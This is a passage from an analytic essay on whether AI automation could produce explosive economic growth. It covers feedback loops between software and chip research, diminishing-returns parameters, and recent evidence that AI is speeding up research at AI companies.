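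People who expect explosive growth argue that the gain from automating some tasks would allow time to automate the rest. The economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated this in *The Great Inflection* (2023). Besiroglu said that even if AI could only ever do three-quarters of all tasks, output could still rise by a factor of ten to a hundred. Meanwhile, the remaining human tasks would become so expensive that investors would spend heavily on automating them. Clancy replied that this incentive grew throughout the twentieth century, as wages rose, without speeding up growth. His reply is also a good answer to Coey's point about bottlenecks. Investors' interest in automating bottlenecks helps explain why automation has continued, but it doesn't show that automation will speed up.

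Besiroglu's better argument is that a general AI system could take on many tasks at once, whereas earlier machines each automated a small part of production and firms had to reorganise around them. More computing power could also partly replace the engineers who used to automate tasks one by one. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks", such as scarce materials, licensing rules, crops that take a season to grow and jobs that a machine could learn only as fast as an apprentice. Assuming that AI can do most or all human tasks, Clancy saw a 10 to 20 percent chance that growth would reach ten times the past century's rate and stay there for at least a decade, while Besiroglu put the chance at 65 percent.

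Which description fits depends on how long the change takes. A twentyfold rise over ten years means growth of 35 percent a year. Over 20 years it means 16 percent, over 50 years 6 percent, and over a century 3 percent, which is the world economy's present rate. A fourfold rise, which is closer to the result of counting from today's starting point, would mean growth of only 15 percent a year even if it took just ten years.

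Hardware growth also depends on which tasks are left to people. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) argues, as Binder does, that industrial expansion doesn't need machines that can do everything, so people could keep work such as dementia care and sport without slowing it. Weak links in the economy as a whole are therefore poor evidence that hardware will grow slowly, but a single essential task left to people in mining, construction, energy or manufacturing could slow it.

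### The pace that explosive growth would need

Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical workers at general physical labour around the end of this decade, and argues that the elasticity of substitution between tasks stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. This holds in the long run in Jones and Tonetti's model, where full automation leads to explosive growth even if the elasticity is low. Until then, growth depends on both the elasticity and the pace of automation.

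The table shows the growth that automation alone would bring, again calculated with Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, and how long the share of all tasks done by people would take to fall from 19 to 5 percent.

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Growth, elasticity 0.3 | Growth, elasticity 0.5 | Years until people do 5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | 2.5% | 3.5% | 78 |
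| 4.2% (computer industry, 1987–2017) | 6.3% | 9.0% | 31 |
| 10% | 16% | 23% | 13 |
| 17% | 30% | 45% | 7 |

If automation continues at its historical pace in private business, it will do little more than sustain past growth rates. If tasks were automated at the computer industry's pace, growth would be two or three times the present world rate for about 30 years, then stall if the last 5 percent of tasks could not be automated. For growth to reach 30 percent a year, the threshold for explosive growth, machines would have to take over about 17 percent of the remaining human tasks every year if the elasticity is 0.3, or about 12 percent if it is 0.5. Those rates are seven to ten times the long-run pace of American business, and three to four times the average pace of the fastest sector that Jones and Tonetti measured.

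## How software and hardware research could speed each other up

In the past, machines did little of the research that led to better machines. If AI systems did that research, every improvement in AI would add to the supply of researchers, and technology could advance faster as it improved. The case for growth that keeps accelerating depends largely on this feedback. Forecasts that extrapolate from past automation include it only at the strength it had in the past.

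### One feedback loop

Suppose AI systems do all the research that improves AI software, on a fixed number of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research. But the AI systems find the easiest improvements first, so the next doubling takes 2^β times as much work, where β measures diminishing returns to research. Since the research also goes twice as fast, each doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the last.

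The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

| β | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fifth doubling | All five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 years | 0.5 years | 0.25 years | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 5 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 4 years | 16 years | 31 years |
| 3.1 | 4.3 years | 18 years | 338 years | 440 years |

Progress accelerates if β is below one and continues at a steady rate if β is exactly one. If β is above one, progress slows down, even though AI does all the research and keeps getting better at it. The last row uses the estimate for the American economy as a whole, so progress in a self-improving technology with ordinary diminishing returns would soon become very slow.

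When β is 0.5, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 3.4 years. This hyperbolic growth ends in a mathematical singularity. When β is 0.99, the singularity is 145 years away, and each doubling takes only 0.7 percent less time than the last. A loop can therefore accelerate growth and still change little for decades. For software, β seems to be close to one, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give roughly even odds that software research alone would keep accelerating once AI did all of it.

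### Adding chips and money to the loop

Better chips can speed up software research by letting a laboratory run more AI researchers, and those researchers can help design better chips. If the AI researchers also raise output in the rest of the economy, there is more money to spend on chips.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues combine these links in one model. AI capacity is the money invested in chips, times price-performance, times software efficiency. Growth is explosive in their sense, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if

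fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1.

The symbols have these meanings:

- fY is the automated share of tasks in producing goods and services, counting only tasks that AI takes over from today's workers.
- fS is the same share in software research, fH in hardware research and fA in all other research.
- βS, βH and βA measure diminishing returns in software, hardware and other research.
- α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, so 1−α is the share that goes to workers.

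The terms come from tracing the effects of a 1 percent rise in AI capacity. Software research effort rises by fS percent, which eventually raises software efficiency by fS/βS percent. In the same way, price-performance rises by fH/βH percent. Extra AI work in ordinary production raises output by fY percent once businesses have reinvested the gains in buildings and equipment, and spending on chips rises by the same percentage. Other research improves technology by fA/βA percent. Reinvestment also multiplies this gain by 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 if capital earns a third of income.

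The four gains together make up the next increase in AI capacity. If a 1 percent increase leads to a further increase of more than 1 percent, each round is larger than the last and growth accelerates. If it leads to less, the rounds shrink and growth settles at a finite rate. Zeira's model has the same kind of repeated reinvestment, but here the money also goes into something that improves through research.

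### How much automation is enough

Davidson and his co-authors set βS at 1, βH at 0.2 and βA at 3.1, based on studies of past research. Automating 1 percent of hardware research therefore adds 5 points to the total (1 ÷ 0.2), compared with 1 point each for goods production and software research and about half a point for other research.

If AI took over the same share f of tasks everywhere, the total would be f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.48), or 7.48f, which passes one when f is about 13 percent. The threshold would be 1/6, or about 17 percent, if AI took over tasks only in software and hardware research, and 1/5, or 20 percent, if it did so only in hardware research. Automating all of software research and nothing else would bring the total to exactly one, the borderline between steady and accelerating growth.

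These thresholds are surprisingly low because chips have a record of very strong returns to research. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for a wider audience, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues estimate that automating a hardware research task has about ten times the effect of automating a task in the production of final goods, whereas the condition above gives a factor of five. They note that growth responds more strongly as automation nears the threshold. About 8 percent automation everywhere doubles the long-run growth rate, and only another 5 points removes any limit on it.

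The 13 percent refers to tasks that people do now, and the machines that take them over must be AI systems, which gain from better software and chips. It therefore isn't comparable with Jones and Tonetti's finding that machines already do 81 percent of tasks in American business. Other machines, such as tractors and looms, replace labour without making chip designers more productive.

### A singularity in six years

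In one simulation, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of tasks in every other sector. When the simulation starts from recent trends in AI progress, growth reaches a singularity within six years. The total in their condition for accelerating growth is then about 1.32. Software research contributes 1.00, which puts growth on the borderline. Hardware research adds 0.25, goods production 0.05 and other research 0.02, so automating 5 percent of hardware research accounts for most of the amount above the borderline.

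The result is sensitive to the estimate for software. If βS were 1.5 instead of 1, the total would fall to 0.99, and even full automation of software research would not lead to an explosion.

Factory output would also be late to accelerate. With 5 percent of goods-producing tasks automated, AI capacity would have to grow about 190-fold in a year for that automation to raise output by 30 percent. If firms spend a steady share of output on chips, that spending grows only as fast as output does. Most of the early acceleration would therefore come from better software and cheaper computing, which would let firms buy more computing power without spending much more on hardware. AI capacity could be growing explosively while the number of steelworks, power stations and chip factories was still growing at ordinary rates.

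The simulation therefore gives much better support for accelerating AI progress than for accelerating hardware production. To speed up production on a similar timescale, AI would have to take over far more than 5 percent of the work in mines, factories and construction. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill separately consider the case where robots do all the work of building chip factories. Any improvement in the robots themselves would then turn steady growth into accelerating growth. They put the chance that this loop alone would keep accelerating at roughly 80 percent, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. This conclusion depends mostly on the premise that physical work is fully automated.

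### When tasks are hard to substitute

Like Zeira's formula, the condition assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between the tasks AI does and those left to people. Suppose AI does 20 percent of hardware research tasks and AI capacity grows a thousandfold. With an elasticity of one, research effort quadruples, and another thousandfold increase quadruples it again. With an elasticity of one half, research effort can never exceed 1.56 times its original level, because people still have to do the other 80 percent of the tasks.

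The history of chip design fits the lower elasticity better. Engineers once drew circuits by hand, and software now does probably far more than a fifth of the work they did then. The computers that run this software also became enormously cheaper, partly because of the chips it helped design. If the 20 percent threshold were right, chip progress should have exploded. Instead, it continued at a roughly steady pace for decades, and only because companies kept adding researchers.

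Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter. They use the term "endogenous dampening" for the effect, in which each additional AI worker adds less as the number of AI workers grows. They show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Whether it does depends on how fast the human share of tasks shrinks, so crossing the 13 or 20 percent threshold once is no longer enough.

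In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) works out how fast AI research would have to progress to produce an intelligence explosion with a fixed number of chips and people. The paper separates two effects of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI gets out of each unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do. If only efficiency grows, the tasks that only people can do eventually hold research back. Growth in capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks, until no task gets enough. An explosion requires both, and rapid progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

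If we measure technology by software efficiency and ignore duplicated research, Tadepalli's two conditions are

β < 1 and μ > (1 − σ) × β.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and μ is the percentage by which the human share of research tasks falls each time efficiency rises by 1 percent. With a β of 0.8 and an elasticity of 0.5, μ must be above 0.4, which means each doubling of efficiency has to cut the share of tasks left to people by at least 24 percent. With an elasticity of 0.3, it has to cut that share by at least 32 percent. People need not disappear from research entirely, as long as their share keeps shrinking at that pace. Tadepalli estimates that recent progress in capability is probably fast enough, while progress in efficiency is almost exactly on the borderline.

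His model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, but research also uses computing power for experiments, such as training trial versions of a model. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well extra thinking can replace this experimental computing power. In the paper's baseline model, the two are strong substitutes. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, the elasticity of substitution is about zero, meaning that extra thinking can hardly replace computing power at all. In that case, even a million excellent AI researchers would mostly be waiting for chips, and software progress could keep accelerating only if the supply of computing power grew too.

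### Moore's law as a guide to future chips

With a βH of 0.2, doubling research effort doubles price-performance five times. This estimate comes from the decades of Moore's law, when chipmakers could keep shrinking transistors. Vinding points out that they can't do this forever.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start with the same five doublings. They assume human thinking makes up about 60 percent of the inputs to hardware research, and equipment and materials the rest, so AI that replaced only the thinking would achieve three doublings. They raise this to six because better chips also allow more capable models to be trained. Then they lower it to about four because the easiest gains have gone, and perhaps further because many experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. They estimate about a 65 percent chance that automated chip research alone would keep accelerating,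 and a 75 percent chance if it were combined with automated software research.

The next table shows how the thresholds change with weaker returns to hardware research, keeping the other values and the easy substitution between tasks.

| Doublings of price-performance per doubling of hardware research | Threshold, all sectors | Threshold, software and hardware research only | Threshold, hardware research only |
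|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (βH = 0.2) | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 3 (βH = 0.33) | 18% | 25% | 33% |
| 1 (βH = 1) | 29% | 50% | 100% |
| 0 (chips stop improving) | 40% | 100% of software research | None |

If returns to chip research were weaker, research alone could not cause an explosion until AI did most or all of that research. But even if chips stopped improving, automating 40 percent of tasks everywhere would be enough to cause one, because a growing economy could still buy more of the same chips. The assumption that substitution is easy matters more than the returns to chip research. If it is wrong, no fixed share of automation below 100 percent is enough, whatever happens to Moore's law.

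### The time it takes to go round

All these models treat feedback as continuous, as if a better chip design immediately sped up work on the next one. But a company first has to finish the design, manufacture the chips and install them. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time needed for one cycle of this feedback the generation time, and proves that a singularity is impossible unless this time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

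He illustrates the idea with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. If AI systems do the work behind Moore's law, each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. In the model, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the third takes six months, and computing power becomes infinite after four years. Real chip factories have a minimum production time, however clever their designers are, so the doublings would eventually stop getting shorter and computing power would stay finite.

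Growth can still be very fast when feedback is delayed. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its square becomes infinite after one year if feedback is continuous. If the feedback arrives only once a year, the quantity grows to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five years. It never becomes infinite, but its growth rate keeps rising. Ord's result is therefore a good reason to distrust a six-year date for a singularity, but a weaker reason to expect slow growth. How much the delay matters depends on the feedback loop. A software improvement can spread to every existing chip within days or weeks, while a new kind of chip may need new machines and a new factory.

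### One trained model, many copies

Growth could also accelerate without better chips or algorithms. Epoch AI points out that a developer can train an AI model once and then run as many copies as its chips allow. With twice as many chips, it can run twice as many copies and also train a better model for all the copies to share, whereas a firm that doubles its workforce has to train every new employee.

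Epoch AI's calculation starts from two assumptions. Running twice as many copies of a model doubles output. And developers can trade training against running: a model with ten times the training needs about 10^c times less computing power to do the same work. Together these imply that output is proportional to

I × T^c,

where I is the computing power for running the model and T is the computing power spent on training it. Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with considerable uncertainty. Doubling both I and T then quadruples output.

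Epoch AI imagines an economy in which AI systems make chips and chips are the only machines. Half of the chips train models, the other half run them, and all output goes into more chips. More training makes each chip more productive, even though the chips themselves never improve, so growth accelerates instead of staying constant as it would in the simple AK model. If the first doubling of the stock of chips takes a year, the next three take about seven, five and three and a half months, and the stock becomes infinite after three years.

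This is the most direct link between hardware scaling and accelerating growth, since the number of machines drives the acceleration. Epoch AI notes that developers can usually trade extra training computation for cuts in running computation over only a few orders of magnitude, and that every task takes some minimum amount of computation, however much the model is trained. The argument therefore supports acceleration only for some number of doublings, after which returns go back to normal. It also assumes stable prices, although a fourfold increase in AI work would probably make that work cheaper.

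The larger omission is the other inputs to chip production. Doubling the number of chips may quadruple the amount of design work and planning, but not the supply of silicon, electricity or factory space. In Binder's calculation for a fully automated economy, data centres account for only half a percent of output on the fastest-growing path. Making data centres more productive would help most if it led to better use of the remaining 99.5 percent.

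### Instructions still need machines

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, build their model around this problem. They divide what production needs into physical action, which "hardware" performs, and instructions, which "software" provides. Hardware includes human muscle as well as machines and chips, and software includes human thinking as well as computer programs. A crane can replace muscles and a program can replace thinking, but instructions can't lift a beam without muscles or a machine. They estimate that in the United States from 1968 to 2019, software in this broad sense grew by 3.5 percent a year and hardware by 1.8 percent.

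How much slow hardware growth limits the economy depends on the elasticity of substitution between hardware and software. Growiec and colleagues set it at 0.83 to match the record of American growth and wages. With their other parameter values, unlimited software would let a given stock of hardware produce about 60 times as much as in a typical year of that period. The limit is much tighter at 0.6, the usual estimate for capital and labour that they cite, where the possible gain is 3.4-fold.

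Even the smaller gain would matter for hardware scaling. Tripling the yearly output of each unit of capital would raise growth from 3.3 to 20 percent a year, using the earlier rough values for reinvestment and wear. Better software could make machines multiply much faster by reducing idle hours and waste and improving factory planning. But once software was abundant, further improvements would add little, and growth would settle at a high rate instead of accelerating. In the framework of Growiec and colleagues, growth accelerates without end only if each unit of hardware also becomes more productive without limit, which thermodynamics rules out.

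*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a later paper with the same framework, argues that growth can speed up tenfold only if machines do everything in either production or research, because the decisions of managers and officials would otherwise hold up the rest. This condition is much stricter than the 13 percent threshold for partial automation, and the disagreement is again about substitution. Tadepalli's conditions lie between the two positions, since they allow people to keep a share of tasks that shrinks but never reaches zero.

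Growiec and colleagues expect a fully automated economy to grow in the long run as fast as its computing power, which they estimate would grow by 20 to 30 percent a year if Moore's law continues. This estimate assumes rapid hardware growth without explaining it. Much of the past growth in computing power came from better chips, which they count as additional hardware, and they expect such improvements to run into physical limits. Binder uses input-output tables to estimate a similar range for a fully automated economy, without assuming that chips improve.

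## Whether software progress is strong enough to sustain itself

Diminishing returns to software research, β, seem close to the level at which automated progress would neither speed up nor slow down, so a modest error in measuring past progress can change which of the two we should expect. Because AI still does only part of the research, the outcome also depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up research as a whole.

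### Measuring software efficiency

If training a model to a fixed level of ability takes 900 chips for a month in one year and 300 chips for a month in the next, software efficiency has tripled. Researchers can't observe this directly because newer models are more capable and also use more computing power. Instead, they estimate how much of the gain in ability the extra computing power explains and credit the rest to software. That remainder also includes the effects of better training data and any mistakes about how many chips a company used.

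Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of software progress that range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. Over five years, software would improve about 8-fold at the lowest rate and 100,000-fold at the highest.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different amounts of the training process. Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, rose about threefold a year. For the whole process, including the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems, Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5 times a year, while Ho estimates 10 times in a 2026 article. Coverage can't explain the almost threefold difference between these two whole-process estimates. Since 2024, outsiders have had little reliable information about the computing power used to train leading models, and errors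 in those figures carry over into the efficiency estimates.

Efficiency gains also depend on the size of the model. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They estimate that pretraining efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. According to Tadepalli's breakdown, their results account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contribute a factor of 2,700, and the remaining changes contribute a factor of about 2.6, or 9 percent a year.

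Some apparent software progress came from running newer algorithms on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which ability equals training computing power multiplied by either software efficiency or that same computing power, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of computing power, raising software efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing unless computing power also increases.

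They also offer a more hopeful explanation, which is that companies expected to have ever more chips and so looked for algorithms that work well at large scale. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have found algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories do to some extent. Past data can't show which explanation is right, because the number of chips grew throughout.

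The cost of running a model matters for automated research as well as the cost of training it, because the running cost determines how many automated researchers a company can run. Tadepalli relies mainly on another estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, who inferred running costs from market prices. They found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

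### A threshold for self-sustaining progress

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep improving at an accelerating rate with no growth in chips, staff or other outside inputs. In their model, it does if

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of software on capability > 1.

The return to research, which is the inverse of β, is the percentage by which software efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. The effect of capability on research is how much research effort a company gains when its AI becomes more capable. The effect of software on capability is how much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency rises. The product of these three is the further gain in software efficiency that follows from an initial gain of 1 percent. The condition that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues derive for several sectors works the same way,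 with added terms for hardware and the wider economy.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about one, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that raising the score by one point takes about 15 percent more software efficiency, which, with a return of one, requires 15 percent more research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would need to have made Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive.

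The estimate of the actual effect starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the coding agent Claude Code. Studies at that time found no clear gain in engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

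Both figures are sensitive to their assumptions. The 15 percent threshold depends on which estimate of software progress is right. The table shows the threshold for each estimate, assuming research inputs tripled every year.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small scale) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
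| 3 times (pretraining) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (whole process) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (whole process) | 2.1 | 7% |

If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, the threshold would be below 9 percent and progress would already be sustaining itself. But a rough check supports the lower estimates. Training computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year, which on the same calibration should add about 10 points to the index annually, and tripling software efficiency should add another 7. The total of about 17 points is slightly more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024, as reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A tenfold rise in software efficiency would add 15 points by itself, exceeding the measured gain even before counting the growth in computing power.

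The 9 percent figure has even weaker support. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises the questions of what Anthropic asked its staff and how long they spent answering. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the median answer was that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. A twofold gain would lower the figure to 4 percent per point.

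Engineers at Anthropic also merged about eight times as much code a day in mid-2026 as in 2024. METR (2026) calculates that this would more than double researchers' output, provided the code is as good as before. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, one standard formula gives a 2.8-fold increase in their output, or about 7 percent per point. This probably overstates the effect on research as a whole, which also depends on chips.

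Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing, so an average over 16 points could understate the recent effect. They conclude that progress has probably not been self-sustaining so far but could become so soon.

### The speed of research inside AI companies

Controlled trials should be better evidence than surveys, but AI has changed faster than researchers can run them. According to METR (2026), experienced open-source developers in early 2025 took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. In a later trial, some of the same developers were about 18 percent faster with AI, though the uncertainty interval ran from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. METR warns that the gain could be much larger for the people and tasks missing from the trial.

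The feedback loop depends more on how fast a whole company progresses than on how fast individual programmers work. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 examining internal data and interviewing staff. Using Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, it estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, which staff used mostly as an assistant (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

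This is the strongest direct evidence that AI is already speeding up software research. Tadepalli uses an estimate that software accounted for 46 percent of past growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. If the same share applied to the index, and computing power has kept contributing as much as before, software's contribution has roughly tripled, since (1.9 − 0.54) ÷ 0.46 is about 3.

But the estimate of 1.9 falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic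 in October 2026* (2026). The acceleration is much smaller on OpenAI's internal version of the index, where leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17 percent more than Epoch AI's longer-run figure of 14.

Even a true doubling of speed would not show that progress can sustain itself. Better assistants could make a company twice as fast, after which its speed might stay constant. Self-sustaining progress requires research to keep getting faster without more chips or staff, and AI companies have been adding both.

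OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching them and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so part of the rise may come from changes in what they delegate.

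Completing tasks is also different from deciding which ideas to try. Researchers credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind OpenAI's recent models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). But some researchers said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights.

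Anthropic's staff told METR that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, and an OpenAI survey of 101 of its research staff suggests a much smaller gain. The survey asked how much of their team they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents, and the median answer was 40 percent. If agents made everyone 12 times as productive, losing even 90 percent of the team would be better than losing the agents. Being willing to lose 40 percent implies that agents make staff about 1.7 times as productive.

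### Experiments need chips

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs used 10 percent. A shortage of chips for experiments could therefore slow even fully automated research.

Whitfill and Wu based their two conflicting estimates on how AI companies respond when the cost of staff changes relative to the cost of chips. The estimates differ because Whitfill and Wu assumed in only one of them that experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. Suppose each experiment needs 1 percent of the computing power of the largest run. If that run becomes ten times as large and the company gets no more chips for experiments, it can run only a tenth as many experiments. If experiments of the original size remain informative, the company can run as many as before, and better software may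 let it run more.

There are reasons to think software progress could sustain itself, and reasons to doubt it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. But researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments, and further research might find better ways to do it.

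OpenAI's experience suggests that chips are scarce. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on its Astra models, and within a week the computing power assigned to one kind of training for them fell by 59 percent. Work on other models expanded enough to offset about 85 percent of the fall, according to the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), so researchers evidently had other uses ready for the chips. In the November survey, researchers would have given up 40 percent of their colleagues, but only 30 percent of their computing power, to keep their agents, so they seem to value chips somewhat more than people. Neither the shift in computing power nor the survey shows how much research would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing.

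Returns to spending more on AI thinking also seem to diminish quickly. Cunningham and other researchers had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. The curve for agents comes from a single run, and newer models may do better.

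Training time is another constraint. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. Unless companies can improve existing models instead of training new ones, what Ord calls the generation time of the feedback loop can't be shorter than the time it takes to train a model.

Tadepalli's results describe what might happen if experiments were no obstacle. For progress to sustain itself, the returns for efficiency and capability must both be above one, and his central estimates are 1.07 and 3.45. When he varied the inputs across the published range, both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. The result depends mostly on how fast AI becomes cheaper to run. Progress never became self-sustaining in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it did in 85 percent of the fifth with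 the fastest.

His figure for capability may be too high. He bases it on METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. By his method, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work left to people, which would reduce that work by 92 percent a year.

Anthropic's figures suggest slower change. Chan and colleagues report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. At that pace, the remaining share would fall by about half in a year. With this rate and his other values, Tadepalli's formula gives a return for capability of just under one, down from 3.45. Five months of data from one company isn't conclusive, and companies may be slow to use abilities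 that AI already has. Still, the capability condition looks much less secure than his central estimate suggests.

### Checkable tasks and broader ability

Software research could accelerate without a similar acceleration in everything else AI does. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output in the wider economy. Software progress needs only narrow capabilities to sustain itself. Broad capabilities also accelerate if each gain in software efficiency keeps improving them about as much as before, but they may not if those improvements shrink quickly.

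There is good reason to expect narrow capabilities to improve faster, because in mathematics and programming a model can make many attempts, quickly find out which succeeded and learn from them. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where results may take longer, cost more and be harder to interpret. Much of the work of expanding hardware production is similar to biology in this respect. A program can measure in seconds whether new code runs faster, but a change to a mine or a chip factory may take months to assess. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast concerns well-specified tasks, so it is much better evidence of progress in narrow capabilities than in the ones that would make factories multiply.

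Software progress, too, is limited by the parts that improve least. If two parts of training each use half the computing power and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of growth that end when the neglected parts become the bottleneck.

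Narrow progress might still lead to broad progress. For example, an AI system built to do well on tests could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would be especially useful in robotics and other fields where data are expensive. But current evidence doesn't show that this will happen, and faster progress in programming is not a measure of progress in physical work.

### Software on a fixed number of chips

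So far, software progress has multiplied the gains from hardware growth but has not become independent of it. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year while the world's AI computing power grew at a similar pace, and software research used much of that added computing power. To sustain itself, software progress would have to keep accelerating after the number of chips stopped growing.

The return to research would also have to be well above one. If AI did all the research and the return stayed at 1.07, software efficiency would have to double about 51 times before progress became ten times as fast. That is a gain of about two million billion times, which is implausible as a forecast. With a return of 1.9, about seven doublings, or a gain of 128 times, would be enough. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. They calculate that returns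 in this range, with full automation and no other bottlenecks, would make progress ten times as fast within about 18 months.

Software could therefore plausibly improve much faster than hardware for a few years. The case that this acceleration could continue without more chips is weaker, because returns would have to stay high, small experiments would have to remain useful, and better algorithms would have to work without larger training runs. If any of these conditions fails, software progress will again only multiply what the available hardware can do.

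## How fast chips, power and robots are growing, and what limits them

The world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The closest estimate Epoch AI has for earlier years covers only Nvidia chips, whose computing power grew 2.3-fold a year from 2019, doubling every ten months. The table compares this growth with growth in other kinds of hardware and in the spending behind them. The spending figures come from the accounts of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, and from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading-edge chips. The electricity figures come from the International Energy Agency, and the robot figures from the International Federation of Robotics.

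| | Recent growth | Earlier growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power | 3.3-fold a year since 2022 | 2.3-fold a year from 2019 (Nvidia only) |
| Capital spending of the five cloud companies | 83% a year, 2024–2026 | 21% a year, 2022–2024 |
| TSMC's investment in factories and equipment | 44% a year, 2024–2026 | roughly flat, 2021–2024 |
| World electricity demand | 4.3% in 2024 | 2.5% in 2023 |
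| Stock of industrial robots | 9% in 2024 | 12% a year in the early 2020s |

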